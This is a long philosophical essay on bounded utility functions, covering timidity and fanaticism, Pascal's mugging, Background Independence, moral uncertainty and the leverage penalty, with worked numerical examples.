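An agent with the utility function 1 − e^(−n/K) is timid. If n is the number of years of happy life and K is ten billion, she accepts the first eleven exchanges, which give her a 98.9 per cent chance of 100 billion years. She refuses the twelfth, and would still refuse it if the devil offered 3↑↑↑↑3 years instead of a trillion.

The same arithmetic applies to lives saved. A gamble that has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing n secure lives can never be worth more than 0.999, however large its prize. She refuses every such gamble once e^(−n/K) is at most 0.001, which happens when n reaches about 6.9K. If K is ten billion, that is 69 billion lives, a little over eight times the world's present population.

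The shape of the function determines how quickly she becomes timid. The table compares the function above with n/(n + K), which approaches its limit more slowly. For each function, it gives the number of secure lives at which no prize justifies a given risk of losing them all.

| Risk of losing everything | 1 − e^(−n/K) | n/(n + K) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 6.9K | 999K |
| One in a million | 13.8K | about a million K |
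| One in a billion | 20.7K | about a billion K |

With the first function, doubling the number of secure lives from 6.9K to 13.8K makes the agent a thousand times as cautious. With the second, she becomes cautious in proportion to what she has to lose, which seems much more natural. But as we saw earlier, the more lives she has saved, the less the second function protects her from the mugger.

### How costly is timidity?

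Critics of bounded utility could simply say that the twelfth exchange is obviously good. Beckstead and Thomas offer further arguments for people who don't find this obvious. One is that a timid agent's choices depend on lives she can't affect, such as those in the past or in distant galaxies.

One argument breaks the timid choice into smaller steps. Suppose a raffle gives you a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. A timid agent might refuse to lower that chance to 9.9 per cent, however many more lives she could save by doing so. Now suppose we modify the machine that carries out the rescue so that, if you win, it saves 10,000 people 99 per cent of the time and 999 people the other 1 per cent. This is clearly better than saving 1,000 every time you win. A second change raises 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers 999 to 998, which again looks like an improvement. After a thousand such changes,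 the machine saves 10^1,003 people when it works and nobody when it fails. You now have a 9.9 per cent chance of saving that many people, which is the offer the timid agent refused, so she was wrong to refuse it if every change was an improvement.

A bounded agent has to reject one of the changes. 1,000 lives are enough to make her refuse only if K is at most about 217. If K is 200, she accepts the first change but rejects the second, because saving 90,000 more people when the machine works is worth less to her than saving one more person in the rare case when it fails. Nobody proposes a bound that low, but multiplying K and all the numbers of lives by 50 million gives the same pattern with K at ten billion.

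Another example shows that the caution extends to even odds. A fair coin decides between a very long life and a short period of misery:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10^10 years of happy life | One hour of misery |
| Option B | 10^80 years of happy life | One hour and one second of misery |

If 10^10 years bring you close enough to the upper limit, you should choose A. With K at 200 million years, the extra 10^80 years of happiness would add only about 2 × 10^-22 to your utility. If a second of misery matters as much as a second of happiness, the extra second of misery would subtract about 1.6 × 10^-16, about 800,000 times as much. Yet most people would surely accept another second of misery for the chance of a life 10^70 times as long.

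A defender of a bound can reply that nobody has a clear idea of what 10^80 years would be like. Our sense that each exchange is worth making comes from cases like the first few, where ten times as much life is plainly worth a 0.1 per cent risk, and a bounded agent accepts those. At the eleventh exchange, she has a 98.9 per cent chance of living several times longer than the universe has existed, and it isn't foolish for her to decline further exchanges. The reply is weaker for other people's lives, because the gain there is more people who would each have an ordinary good life, and we know what such a life is like.

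Fanaticism has serious problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas show that, even without the rest of expected utility theory, it implies that some St Petersburg-style gambles are better than each of their own outcomes. It also leads to what they call infinity obsession. If you would exchange any certain finite life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some much longer finite life, then you should also exchange it for the same chance of an infinite life, which is at least as good as the longer finite one. The same reasoning works for any probability above zero, so, as in Pascal's wager, any chance of an infinite life in heaven would be better than any certain finite life. Beckstead and Thomas don't say whether to accept timidity or fanaticism.

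### The lower limit

The lower bound on utility, which protects an agent from threats, is harder to defend than the upper bound. When utility is already near the lower bound, a further catastrophe can reduce it only slightly, which is why the agent in the earlier example preferred a coffee to rescuing a thousand people.

She would also take appalling risks. With K still at ten billion, suppose she can either accept the deaths of 70 billion people or take a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 99.9 per cent chance that some larger number do. The certain loss lowers her utility by 0.99909. The gamble lowers her expected utility by at most 0.999, however many people might die, so she takes it even if the larger number is 3↑↑↑↑3.

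Beckstead and Thomas think this is worse than timidity about gains, because additional years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. One can believe that a very good world can't get much better, but it is much harder to believe that a very bad world can't get much worse.

Limiting utility above but not below is a natural compromise, but it removes only half of the problem that a bound was meant to solve. The agent would turn away a mugger who promised enormous benefits but pay one who threatened enormous harm. She would also give up an excellent future to avoid even a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible one.

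### Gambles that are better for everyone

Many people who care about large numbers of lives think the goodness of an outcome is the total welfare in it. They can have a bounded utility function and still rank outcomes by total welfare, since a smooth bound changes only how they rank gambles. For example, a commenter in *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* suggests maximising the expected value of the arctangent of total welfare.

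Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that this combination sometimes requires an agent to choose a prospect that is "better for no one and worse for some". This conflicts with ex ante Pareto, the principle that, roughly, if one option gives everyone at least as good a prospect as another and gives some people a better one, it is the better option. In a talk at the Australian National University, Kosonen attributes the conflict to utility being a non-linear function of total welfare.

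Suppose 200 billion people are in danger. Plan A saves exactly half of them, chosen by lot, so each person has a 50 per cent chance of survival. Plan B has a 99 per cent chance of saving them all and a 1 per cent chance of saving nobody, which raises each person's chance to 99 per cent. Each person faces only two outcomes, living or dying, so even the most cautious would want B for their own sake. But an agent whose utility function is 1 − e^(−n/K), where n is the number saved and K is ten billion, gives A a utility of 0.99995 and B an expected utility of only 0.99. She therefore chooses A, although this almost halves every person's chance of survival.

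With smaller numbers, the conflict remains but becomes trivial. If only 2,000 people are in danger, she faces the earlier choice between 1,000 lives and 2,000, and goes against everyone's interests only if B's chance of success is between 50 and 50.0000025 per cent. A defender can therefore say that, as long as K is much larger than the number of people she can affect, her bound will never lead her to go against everyone's interests in practice.

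She might also defend choosing A on the ground that Plan B carries a 1 per cent risk that everyone dies, which would also end their languages and institutions and prevent any descendants they might have had. Someone can care about these losses in addition to what happens to each person. But that would justify a special concern about extinction, not a general limit on the value of lives. If another 200 billion people were safe elsewhere and shared the same culture, this reason for choosing A would mostly disappear, but the agent with this bounded utility function would still choose A.

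A more radical reply questions the principle. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we pick that person out, so the principle gives inconsistent results unless we restrict it. To apply this to the two plans, suppose the lots for plan A have been drawn but nobody has seen them. If we pick people out by name, each has a better chance of surviving under B. If we pick them out as "the holder of a winning lot" or "the holder of a losing lot", B is worse for half of them, because the winners are certain to survive under A and have only a 99 per cent chance under B.

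Mahtani points out in *Frege's puzzle and the ex ante Pareto principle* that the principle has been central to welfare economics since John Harsanyi used it to defend utilitarianism. The problem therefore affects many theories besides this one. It gives the defender of bounded utility some relief, but probably not enough. Nobody in the example knows who holds a winning lot. If we asked each person which plan to adopt, all 200 billion would answer B, and the agent would have to explain to them why she was choosing A.

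The defender's other option is to deny that total welfare measures how good an outcome is. Cibinel notes that, under weak assumptions, ex ante Pareto and a dominance principle imply that we should rank policies by the sum of individuals' utilities, meaning the numbers whose expected value each person maximises. Each person's utility could then have a limit without any further limit on the sum. In the example, survival is worth the same to everyone, so the sum favours B.

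### Should a group have a bound?

If the limits apply to individuals, it is unclear whether a group should have one too. One participant in the online discussions, considering an artificial agent that would act for humanity as a whole, granted that each person's utilities might have a low limit but doubted that the group's should. He argued that people who want fairly ordinary things for themselves often find that the best way to get them is to build a nation or a civilisation, and they come to care about what it achieves after they are gone. He also counted everyone who might ever live as part of the group, and that number has no obvious limit.

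Another participant replied that people who will exist only after the agent is built can't influence its design, so its designers don't need to make concessions to them. If the designers and their contemporaries care about future people, their utility functions already include that concern.

The disagreement is partly about what people's utilities depend on. Suppose each of a million people cares only about their own life and has a utility between 0 and 1. The sum can be as high as a million, and adding another million people raises that maximum to two million. If possible future people count too, the sum has no limit, and a mugger can promise to create as many satisfied people as he needs.

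Suppose a million people all care about the number n of strangers who survive, and each has the utility function 1 − e^(−n/K) with the same K. The sum of these functions is a million times each person's own function, so it ranks gambles in the same way. The group is therefore exactly as cautious as each of its members, and no easier for a mugger to exploit.

If the members have different bounds, the result depends on how we put their utilities on a common scale. Suppose half have a K of 10^10 and half have a K of 10^20. If everyone's utility runs from 0 to 1, the best possible outcome is worth about 2 × 10^10 times as much to the group as saving the first life. If we assume that the first life matters equally to everyone, the best outcome is worth about 5 × 10^19 times as much. If the probability that a mugger delivers is 10^-18 and five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life, the group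 refuses every mugger on the first scale and pays some on the second. The individuals' preferences between gambles don't determine which scale is right.

The reply about future people correctly describes who can bargain over the agent's design, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks future people matter whether or not anyone now alive cares about them. For that person, the group includes future people from the start, and a limit on the group's joint utility means that beyond some point, new people matter less because others came before them.

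### What a bound implies about the future

People often favour a bound because they think a secure and very good future would be almost as good as the best possible one. Forethought tests this idea by defining value through gambles, with extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly achieve at 1. A future is "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, meaning it is better than a gamble with equal chances of extinction and the best feasible future.

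The test case is a "common-sense utopia", which Forethought describes as a society of a hundred billion people at any time, all very happy and free, with little suffering among animals or artificial minds. If value is linear in resources, this future is worth almost nothing compared with the best. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. On the linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. A comment in the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* warns against picturing a future with such a low score as barren, since it could be wonderful for everyone who lived in it.

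Forethought argues that most bounded views don't avoid this conclusion. If the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity probably contributes only a tiny part of the total. A smooth curve is almost straight over so short a stretch, so on such a view value is in practice linear in humanity's resources. This inference works for n/(n + K), which becomes straighter over any given stretch as n grows, but it can fail for 1 − e^(−n/K). An agent with that second function is equally cautious about a given gamble however many people exist elsewhere, so her choices are close to linear only if humanity's possible contribution is much smaller than K.

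The alternative is to place the limit on the difference that humanity makes. Forethought objects that this violates stochastic dominance. An agent with this view may reject one option for another even though the first has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of overall goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some. She must also decide how to combine good things with bad ones, and this choice matters a great deal.

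Suppose one future contains 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad, another contains 5 units of good and nothing bad, and a bounded function assigns n units the value 1 − e^(−n/2). If we apply the function to the good and the bad separately and then subtract, the first future is worth 0.993 − 0.393 = 0.60 and the second is worth 0.92, so the second ranks higher. If we subtract before applying the function, the first future has 9 units and is worth 0.99, so it ranks above the second, which is still worth 0.92.

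Bounding goods and bads separately makes an agent intolerant of even a tiny proportion of bad. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star is enough to bring the good halfway to its limit, and bad things count symmetrically. A civilisation then fills every reachable galaxy and is almost perfect, but contains about one star system's worth of misery. Its good is close to the limit, but the misery subtracts about half of that, so the future either barely counts as mostly great or falls short. If suffering counts for more than happiness, even less misery would have this effect.

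Subtracting first avoids this, but it lets a tiny change greatly alter the value of the whole. A million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of equally intense misery cancel out, so together they are worth no more than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes the whole mostly great. Forethought finds this implausible. It adds that if the value of bad futures has no lower bound or a very low one, such a view may favour extinction, because even a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of an excellent one.

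Someone who prefers the certain civilisation of 10^100 people to the gamble therefore can't assume that a bound will fit her other judgements. If she wants a common-sense utopia to be nearly as good as anything could be, she needs a low limit on the difference humanity makes, and she has to subtract the bad from the good before applying that limit. She must then accept that one more happy star system can make up for a million galaxies of misery.

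## What if an agent does not know how close it is to its bound, or whether it has one?

If each additional good life adds less value than the last, the value of one more depends on how many people have already lived well. Nobody knows that number, because historians can only guess how people fared in most past societies, and other galaxies may contain lives we will never hear of. An agent whose bound applies to the total therefore can't tell how close she is to that bound.

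### The Egyptology objection

Philosophers first met this difficulty in a theory that ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. A couple who accepted that theory would have to ask whether having a child would raise or lower the average. The answer depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems irrelevant to their decision. Jefferson McMahan raised this objection in 1981, though people often credit it to Derek Parfit. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that bounded utility functions face a version of it too.

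Suppose an agent's utility is x/(x + K), where x is the total number of good lives that are ever lived and K is 10 billion. She can add 10 billion good lives for certain, or take a 50 per cent chance of adding 30 billion. The table shows how much each option adds to her expected utility.

| Good lives already lived | 10 billion for certain | 50 per cent chance of 30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.375 |
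| 20 billion | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 100 billion | 0.0076 | 0.0097 |

She should take the certain option if fewer than 20 billion people have lived well, and the gamble if more have. Perhaps 100 billion people have lived before us, but she can't look up how many of them had good lives. The Egyptians alone could change her choice only if the rest of the total was already close to 20 billion. But there could easily be enough lives in distant galaxies to change it.

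With b good lives in the background, a further n lives raise her utility by

K/(b + K) × n/(n + b + K).

The fraction K/(b + K) is the same for every option, so it can't affect her choice. Dropping it leaves her original function with b added to K. An agent with 100 billion past lives to count therefore behaves exactly like one with no past lives to count and a K of 110 billion.

The agent violates what Wilkinson calls Background Independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when we add the same fixed amount of value to every outcome of both.

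### Functions that ignore the background

Very few utility functions satisfy this principle. Adding b lives to every outcome replaces u(x) with u(x + b). The agent's preferences between gambles stay the same only if the new function is a rescaling of the old one, so that u(x + b) = a·u(x) + c for some positive a. Adding b lives must then multiply the slope by the same factor a at every point. For a smooth function, this is possible for every b only if the slope is constant or changes by a fixed percentage with each life, which makes the function linear or exponential.

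The exponential function 1 − e^(−x/K) passes the test. If K is 10 billion and nobody has lived before, the certain option in the table is worth 0.63 and the gamble 0.48. If 100 billion people have already lived well, both values shrink by a factor of about 22,000, so the certain option is still worth about a third more. The agent can therefore choose between them without finding out how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

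But this function has an upper limit and no lower one. If a miserable life cancels out a good one, x can fall below zero, and the loss of utility then grows exponentially with the number of miserable lives. Suppose a mugger demands five dollars, worth a thousandth of a life, and threatens to create miserable lives if he doesn't get it. The threat has a probability of 10^-18. An agent with linear utility gives in when he threatens to create about 10^15 lives, while the exponential agent gives in at about 115 billion. Because the background makes no difference to her, she would give in at that number however well the world had gone until then.

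Earlier examples valued losses with a mirror image of the function for gains, which gives the combined function a limit at each end. But its slope no longer changes by a fixed percentage throughout, so the background matters again. If the total can be any positive or negative number, no utility function with limits at both ends satisfies Background Independence.

Wilkinson also defends Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying all the values in two gambles by the same positive number shouldn't change which is better. The exponential function violates this principle because an agent who has it demands better odds to gamble on doubling the number of lives she saves when the numbers are larger. Only a linear function satisfies both principles, so accepting both rules out a bound.

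### Years of research with a known answer

An agent might accept the exponential function, and its lack of a lower bound, to avoid the Egyptology objection. But Wilkinson has a second objection to people who satisfy Background Independence and still refuse long shots. It concerns the Indus Valley civilisation, about which we know even less than about ancient Egypt.

Suppose an agent can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving some vast number. If she knew the value of life in the Indus Valley, she would save the 1,000, whatever that value was. But she doesn't know it, and her uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with such heavy tails that it has no average. Half of the probability lies within a billion lives of the centre.

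Saving 1,000 people brings the total up to a given level only if it would otherwise have fallen short by 1,000 or less, which is very unlikely when her uncertainty is so wide. The long shot has a one-in-a-million chance of making up any shortfall, provided the prize is large enough. The long shot therefore raises her chance of reaching every level by more than the certain rescue does, which means it stochastically dominates the rescue.

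If she accepts stochastic dominance, she must now take the long shot. But she knows that if she spent years studying the Indus Valley, she would switch to the certain rescue whatever she found. Wilkinson thinks this is even more absurd than having her choice depend on facts about Egypt.

An agent who maximises the expectation of a function with limits at both ends never gets into this position. Her expected utility is an average over the possible backgrounds, so an option that was better against every background would also be better overall. She takes the long shot only if she would take it against some of those backgrounds. The drawback of this consistency is that Egypt becomes relevant to her choice. The exponential agent can't take the average, because the possibility of vast misery in the past makes her expected utility negative infinity for both options.

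*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines the Indology objection together with a related argument by Beckstead and Thomas about remote parts of space and time. Fanatical agents can be just as inconsistent. For example, one who owned a St Petersburg ticket would pay not to learn what she had won. Both cases involve gambles without a finite average, so the Indology objection gives little reason to prefer unbounded utility to bounded utility.

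### Leaving out what nobody can change

The obvious reply to the Egyptology objection is that an agent should apply her bound only to what she can affect. She would then start counting from zero and choose the certain 10 billion lives in the table, whatever happened in the past.

But what she can affect changes over time. Suppose that today she can secure 100 billion good lives, and that tomorrow she will face the choice in the table. Today she can affect both, so she counts everything and plans to take the gamble tomorrow. By tomorrow, the 100 billion lives are in the past, so she leaves them out and chooses the certain option, although she has learned nothing new. If she foresees this, she will accept a loss today to prevent herself from switching. Such a view can also violate stochastic dominance, as Forethought pointed out about limits on the difference humanity makes.

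One could also subtract the past before comparing the options. Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory takes the difference in utility between two options in each state of the world and averages these differences. This helps with some gambles that have infinitely many outcomes, but it changes nothing here. With 100 billion past lives, the gamble is better by 0.0119 if it succeeds and worse by 0.0076 if it fails. The average is 0.0022 in the gamble's favour, the same as the difference between the two entries in the table.

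If she instead subtracted the numbers of lives before applying the bound, she would be using the method of the man on the couch, who gave two rescues a higher total value separately than together and could lose money in a circle of trades.

### Accepting the dependence

The remaining reply is that the dependence is real but seldom matters. With the function x/(x + K) and no past lives, the agent in the table would prefer a chance of saving 2,000 people to saving 1,000 for certain if that chance was above 50.000005 per cent. With 100 billion past lives, the figure is 50.0000005 per cent, and no decision anyone actually faces depends on that difference.

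The background could matter much more in Pascal's mugging. Her probability threshold for paying five dollars is about 0.001/(b + K). With no background and K at 10 billion, the threshold is 10^-13, so she refuses a mugger whose promise has a probability of 10^-18. If she knew that the universe contained 10^20 good lives, the threshold would be 10^-23, and she would pay him if he promised enough. So she seems to need to know roughly how many good lives the universe contains before she can refuse him.

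However, she can refuse the mugger without knowing how many other good lives there are. If there are none, five dollars is worth 10^-13 of her utility range, and the mugger's offer is worth at most 10^-18. If there are 10^20, the offer is better than the five dollars, but only by about 10^-28, because nothing she does adds much to so large a total. When she averages over the two possibilities, keeping the five dollars has the higher expected utility unless the probability that there are no other good lives is below about 10^-15.

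One version of the mugging, from online discussions, uses this feature against an egoist with bounded utility. A man remembers 50 billion years of happy life, and his utility is 1 − e^(−n/K), where n is the number of years he lives and K is one billion. If his memories are true, an endless happy future could add only about 2 × 10^-22 to his utility. A mugger tells him that the memories are false and that he is quite young, and offers him a trillion years of life in exchange for one year.

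Suppose the man thinks there is a 10^-16 probability that all this is true. If his memories are genuine, a year is worth only 2 × 10^-31 to him. If the mugger is telling the truth, the trillion years are worth almost the whole range of his utility, so the offer has an expected value of about 10^-16. He accepts, even though he would have refused the same offer if he had been certain of his age.

But he should also consider the possibility that his memories are false and the mugger still can't help. In that case, he is young and a year of life is worth about 10^-9. If he gives this a probability above one in ten million, the expected loss from giving up the year is more than 10^-16, and he should refuse. Once he seriously doubts his memory, he should choose roughly as a young man would. The mugger succeeds only if the man has almost no reason to doubt his memories other than the mugger's story.

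### When the location of the bound is uncertain

An agent might know all about the past and still be unsure where her bound lies. Suppose her utility function is 1 − e^(−n/K), where n is the number of lives she saves. She thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that K is 10^10 and a 1 per cent chance that it is 10^20. Her choices then depend on how she puts the two functions on a common scale, as with the group whose members had different bounds.

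If the first life matters equally under both values of K, she pays five dollars to a mugger whose promise has a probability of 10^-18, and would do so even if her confidence in the higher K were only slightly above one in 100,000. If instead the best possible outcome matters equally under both, she refuses, behaving almost as though K were certainly 10^10.

Someone who thinks that utilities merely summarise her preferences can consider both possibilities and ask herself whether she would pay. Her answer shows which scale fits her preferences. Someone who thinks there is a fact about how much lives matter, but is unsure what it is, can't settle the scale this way.

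### One per cent for an unbounded theory

The problem is harder if the agent gives some credence, or degree of belief, to the view that value has no bound. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommend that people who are unsure which moral theory is true maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the moral reason to choose it if that theory is true. To find the option's expected choiceworthiness, the agent multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory and adds up the results.

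Suppose an agent has 99 per cent credence in a theory that bounds value at 10 billion lives and 1 per cent in one on which value is linear, and that both theories count the first life as 1 unit. If she were certain of the linear theory, a mugger whom she gives a 10^-18 probability of keeping his word would need to promise about 10^15 lives to get her five dollars. With her credence split, he needs to promise about 10^17, which is only 100 times as many. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on approaches of this kind, any credence at all in fanaticism makes an agent fanatical.

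The essay *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* defends this result with an analogy. Suppose you want there to be as many apples as possible, but don't know whether the possible number is unlimited or at most 100 trillion. You should mostly act as if it is unlimited, because far more apples are at stake if it is. We can compare the stakes this way because an apple is the same thing on both hypotheses. But when two theories disagree about how much each additional life is worth, we can't simply compare how many units of value are possible under each.

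An agent may be unable to rule out unbounded theories altogether. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers the argument that every rational person's utility function is bounded and that moral theories must be bounded too. He replies that it seems reasonable to value happy days linearly, so we can't be certain that rationality requires a bound. Savage's axioms and McGee's bets don't provide that certainty either, since one can reasonably reject some of their assumptions. A small doubt about any of these arguments leaves the agent with some credence in the linear theory.

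### Comparing one theory with another

The 1 per cent can dominate only if the two theories share a scale. Since each theory's zero and unit are arbitrary, neither theory can be used to work out how their units compare. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose a universal scale, independent of any particular theory. Baker notes that this creates a further difficulty, because for every theory there is another on which the same options are best but everything is a million times as important. We could not discover which of the two is true through thought experiments about particular cases, yet the answer greatly affects how much influence the theory should have.

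She could avoid the comparison by normalising the theories, which means rescaling them so that their values have the same spread. Suppose her only options are to pay the mugger or refuse, and she sets the difference in value between them at 1 on each theory. Each theory then counts in proportion to her credence in it, so refusing wins by 0.99 to 0.01 however many lives the mugger promises.

But normalising makes her insensitive to what is at stake. Baker imagines someone who divides her credence equally between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duty to help the poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that teaches people to take it easy. Normalising gives the two equal influence, though most of us would think she should devote far more of her effort to the poor.

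With this method, adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the decision. Suppose she could also throw away $1,000. On the bounded theory, this is 200 times as bad as losing five dollars, so after rescaling, the advantage of refusing shrinks to 0.005. On the linear theory, $1,000 is negligible next to the mugger's promise, so the advantage of paying is still almost 1. Weighted by her credences, the case for paying is now about twice as strong as the case for refusing. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord equalise the variance of the theories' values instead of their range, but she still pays in this example.

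She could prevent this by rescaling each theory by the best and worst outcomes it allows anywhere, not just among the present options. But a linear theory has an infinite range, so dividing by that range would leave it with no influence. She would then have excluded the theory by her choice of method, though she had found no reason to think it false.

### Putting the bound on the combination

Another approach is to leave the theories as they are and apply a bounded function to choiceworthiness. In Baker's example, an agent gives a moderate theory a credence of 99.999 per cent and a fanatical theory the remaining 0.001 per cent. Option A scores 10 on the moderate theory and 5 on the fanatical one. Option B scores 5 on the moderate theory and 1,000,000 on the fanatical one. Their expected scores are about 10 and 15, so maximising expected choiceworthiness favours B.

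Now suppose she first replaces each score x with 100 × tanh(x/100), a smooth function that stays between −100 and 100. The million becomes almost exactly 100, while the small scores hardly change. A is then worth 9.97 and B about 5, so she follows the moderate theory.

The limit has a drawback when both theories have high stakes. Suppose the agent has a credence of 49 per cent in one theory and 51 per cent in another. One option scores 100,000 on the first theory and zero on the second, while another option scores zero on the first and 10,000 on the second. The limit reduces both high scores to 100, so she chooses the second option although ten times as much is at stake on the first theory. A higher limit would correct this case, but the same problem would arise with larger scores.

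An agent may also doubt whether she should apply a bound to choiceworthiness at all. If she handles this doubt by taking another expectation, the rule without a bound can dominate again, since the stakes can be much higher under that rule. Baker suggests that a defender could stop the regress by holding that she should follow the correct decision theory, even if she doesn't know which one it is. This is consistent, but it gives her no guidance while she is unsure.

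### Rules that a small credence cannot capture

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) formally defines fanaticism for agents who are unsure which ethical theory is true, assuming that the theories share a scale. One example is a firefighting robot with 1 per cent credence in an extreme theory. The paper proves that such a theory can determine the choices of an agent who maximises expected choiceworthiness. The same is true for an agent who uses maximin, which selects the option whose lowest score on any theory is highest.

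A trimmed mean partly protects the agent against extreme scores. For each option, she ranks the theories' scores, weights each by her credence in that theory, removes a fixed share of the total weight from each end and averages the rest. If she removes 5 per cent from each end, a linear theory with a credence of 1 per cent can't raise an option's score by assigning it an astronomical value. But if her credence in that theory rises to 6 per cent, one percentage point remains after trimming, and a large enough value can again outweigh everything else.

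Choosing the option with the highest median score avoids fanaticism completely, according to the paper's proofs. The median is the score with half of the agent's credence on either side, so making an extreme score more extreme can't move it. But for the same reason, the rule ignores high stakes even when they are quite likely to be real. Suppose the agent is 51 per cent confident that an act would do a trivial amount of good and 49 per cent confident that it would be an atrocity. The act's median score is slightly above zero, so by this rule she should do it rather than do nothing.

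## Would it be better to limit probabilities than utilities?

Someone who values every life equally may still be able to avoid giving the mugger her five dollars. She might assign lower probabilities to larger promises, ignore very small probabilities, or adopt a policy of refusing muggers. None of these approaches requires her to accept that the second trillion lives matter less than the first.

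### A penalty for leverage

Hanson proposed making the prior probability that you can affect N people roughly proportional to 1/N. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) calls this the leverage penalty and tells a story in which it fails badly. A shabbily dressed stranger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. You refuse, saying you have perhaps one chance in a googolplex of being able to do so much good. The stranger then tears open the sky with blue fire, and people in the next street scream, so they evidently see it too.

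You refuse again, because neither this nor anything else the stranger could show you would be enough evidence. Raising a probability from one in a googolplex to one in two would take about 3.3 × 10^100 bits. Your eyes supply your brain with perhaps a million usable bits a second, or about 3 × 10^15 in a century. The probability that your neurons rearranged themselves by chance to fake the whole scene is also minute, but it is far higher than one in a googolplex.

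A few days later, a colleague at your physics institute explains dark energy with some simple equations that fit all the telescope data. If she is right, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, provided we don't destroy ourselves first. You could then affect a googolplex people, so under the leverage penalty you have to reject her equations. Rejecting them is much worse than losing five dollars. Whether the equations are true doesn't seem to depend on how many people would live if they were.

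Hanson justifies the penalty by arguing that if one person decides the fate of N others, someone picked at random from the group has only about a 1/N chance of being the decider. Yudkowsky allows 100/N, because as many as ten people might share responsibility for an event and ten separate events might shape a person's fate.

This reasoning doesn't stop people from believing that they matter a great deal. Yudkowsky supposes that the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived will determine whether the universe contains 10^80 centuries of life. The prior probability of being one of them is about 10^-68, which takes only 226 bits of evidence to overcome. You can get that by looking around the room, because hardly anyone else in so large a universe would see what people on Earth see. With 3↑↑↑3 people, no experience is distinctive enough, because far more of them would hallucinate that they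 could save the rest than could actually do so.

The penalty doesn't obviously help Bostrom's Pascal, whose mugger promises happy days to Pascal and affects nobody else. A defender could count days instead of people. Of 10^18 days in a life, very few are days on which the person decides whether to have all the others, so Pascal should doubt that today is one of them. He would also have to doubt a cure for ageing in proportion to the years it offered, but ordinary evidence could overcome that doubt, since a million extra days would require only about 20 bits of evidence.

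### Paying for evidence

Yudkowsky noticed that the leverage penalty leads to more sensible behaviour if the agent keeps multiplying probabilities by utilities. Suppose the stranger promises to save 3↑↑↑3 lives, so his claim starts with a probability of 1 in 3↑↑↑3. The hole in the sky is at least a billion times more likely if he has the powers he claims, which raises the probability to a billion in 3↑↑↑3. Multiplying this by 3↑↑↑3 lives gives an expected value of a billion lives, so the agent pays. She would have valued the offer at a billion lives whatever number he had promised, so he can improve it only by providing better evidence.

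However, the offer was already a bargain before he provided any. A 1 in 3↑↑↑3 chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 lives is worth one life, and the charity in the earlier examples needs $5,000 to save one. The sum over all possible promises also has no limit, because a 1/N chance of saving N lives adds one life to the total for every N.

Yudkowsky therefore multiplies the leverage penalty by the usual penalty for complexity. He thinks this should also make expected utilities finite, which would solve the problem that de Blanc's theorem raises. If the complexity of the mugger's story reduces its probability by a further factor of 10^18, his promise without evidence is worth 10^-18 of a life, however many lives he mentions. Five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life, so the mugger would need evidence that favors his story by more than 10^15 to one.

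Yudkowsky still feels uneasy about an agent who hands over five dollars under a burning sky while remaining almost certain that it will do no good. He thinks he would conclude in that situation that his prior had been wrong. If you gave a specific claim a probability of 10^-100 and then saw evidence of ten billion to one in its favour, you should suspect your original estimate before updating to 10^-90. He compares this to mathematics, where you might give a theorem a 50 per cent chance of being true, then raise this to 91 per cent after seeing a lemma that makes it obvious, though your axioms haven't changed.

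The mugger can then ask Yudkowsky to imagine the evidence. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks the sky has a one in a trillion chance of opening, and that if he saw it open, the mugger would have a one in a thousand chance of telling the truth. Then he must already think the mugger is telling the truth with a probability of at least 10^-15. Yudkowsky replies that he has to actually see the evidence, because nobody with limited computing power can keep all their probabilities consistent. But limited computing power excuses only the inconsistencies he hasn't noticed, and he has noticed this one by doing the calculation.

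It is also doubtful that anyone believes the tiny probabilities that the leverage penalty implies. Suppose the stranger adds, with the sky still open, that if he is telling the truth about the lives, a certain outsider will win tomorrow's horse race. An agent who gave him a billion chances in 3↑↑↑3 of telling the truth would ignore the tip, but most of us would take it seriously enough to at least look up the horse's odds.

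### Copies of the same person

In *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, Alex Mennen discusses a case that Hanson's reasoning doesn't seem to cover. Suppose there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of you. A mugger with real powers approaches one copy and will kill the rest unless that copy pays. The copies all think alike, so you are choosing a policy for all of them. A policy of paying saves almost 3↑↑↑3 lives whichever copy he approaches, so its value doesn't depend on your being that copy.

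Readers replied that you should compare this world with a much more likely one that has N copies of you and no genuine muggers. If one in ten billion of those copies meets a liar, a policy of paying loses five dollars N/10^10 times. That loss outweighs the benefit of paying in the first world if genuine muggers are improbable enough.

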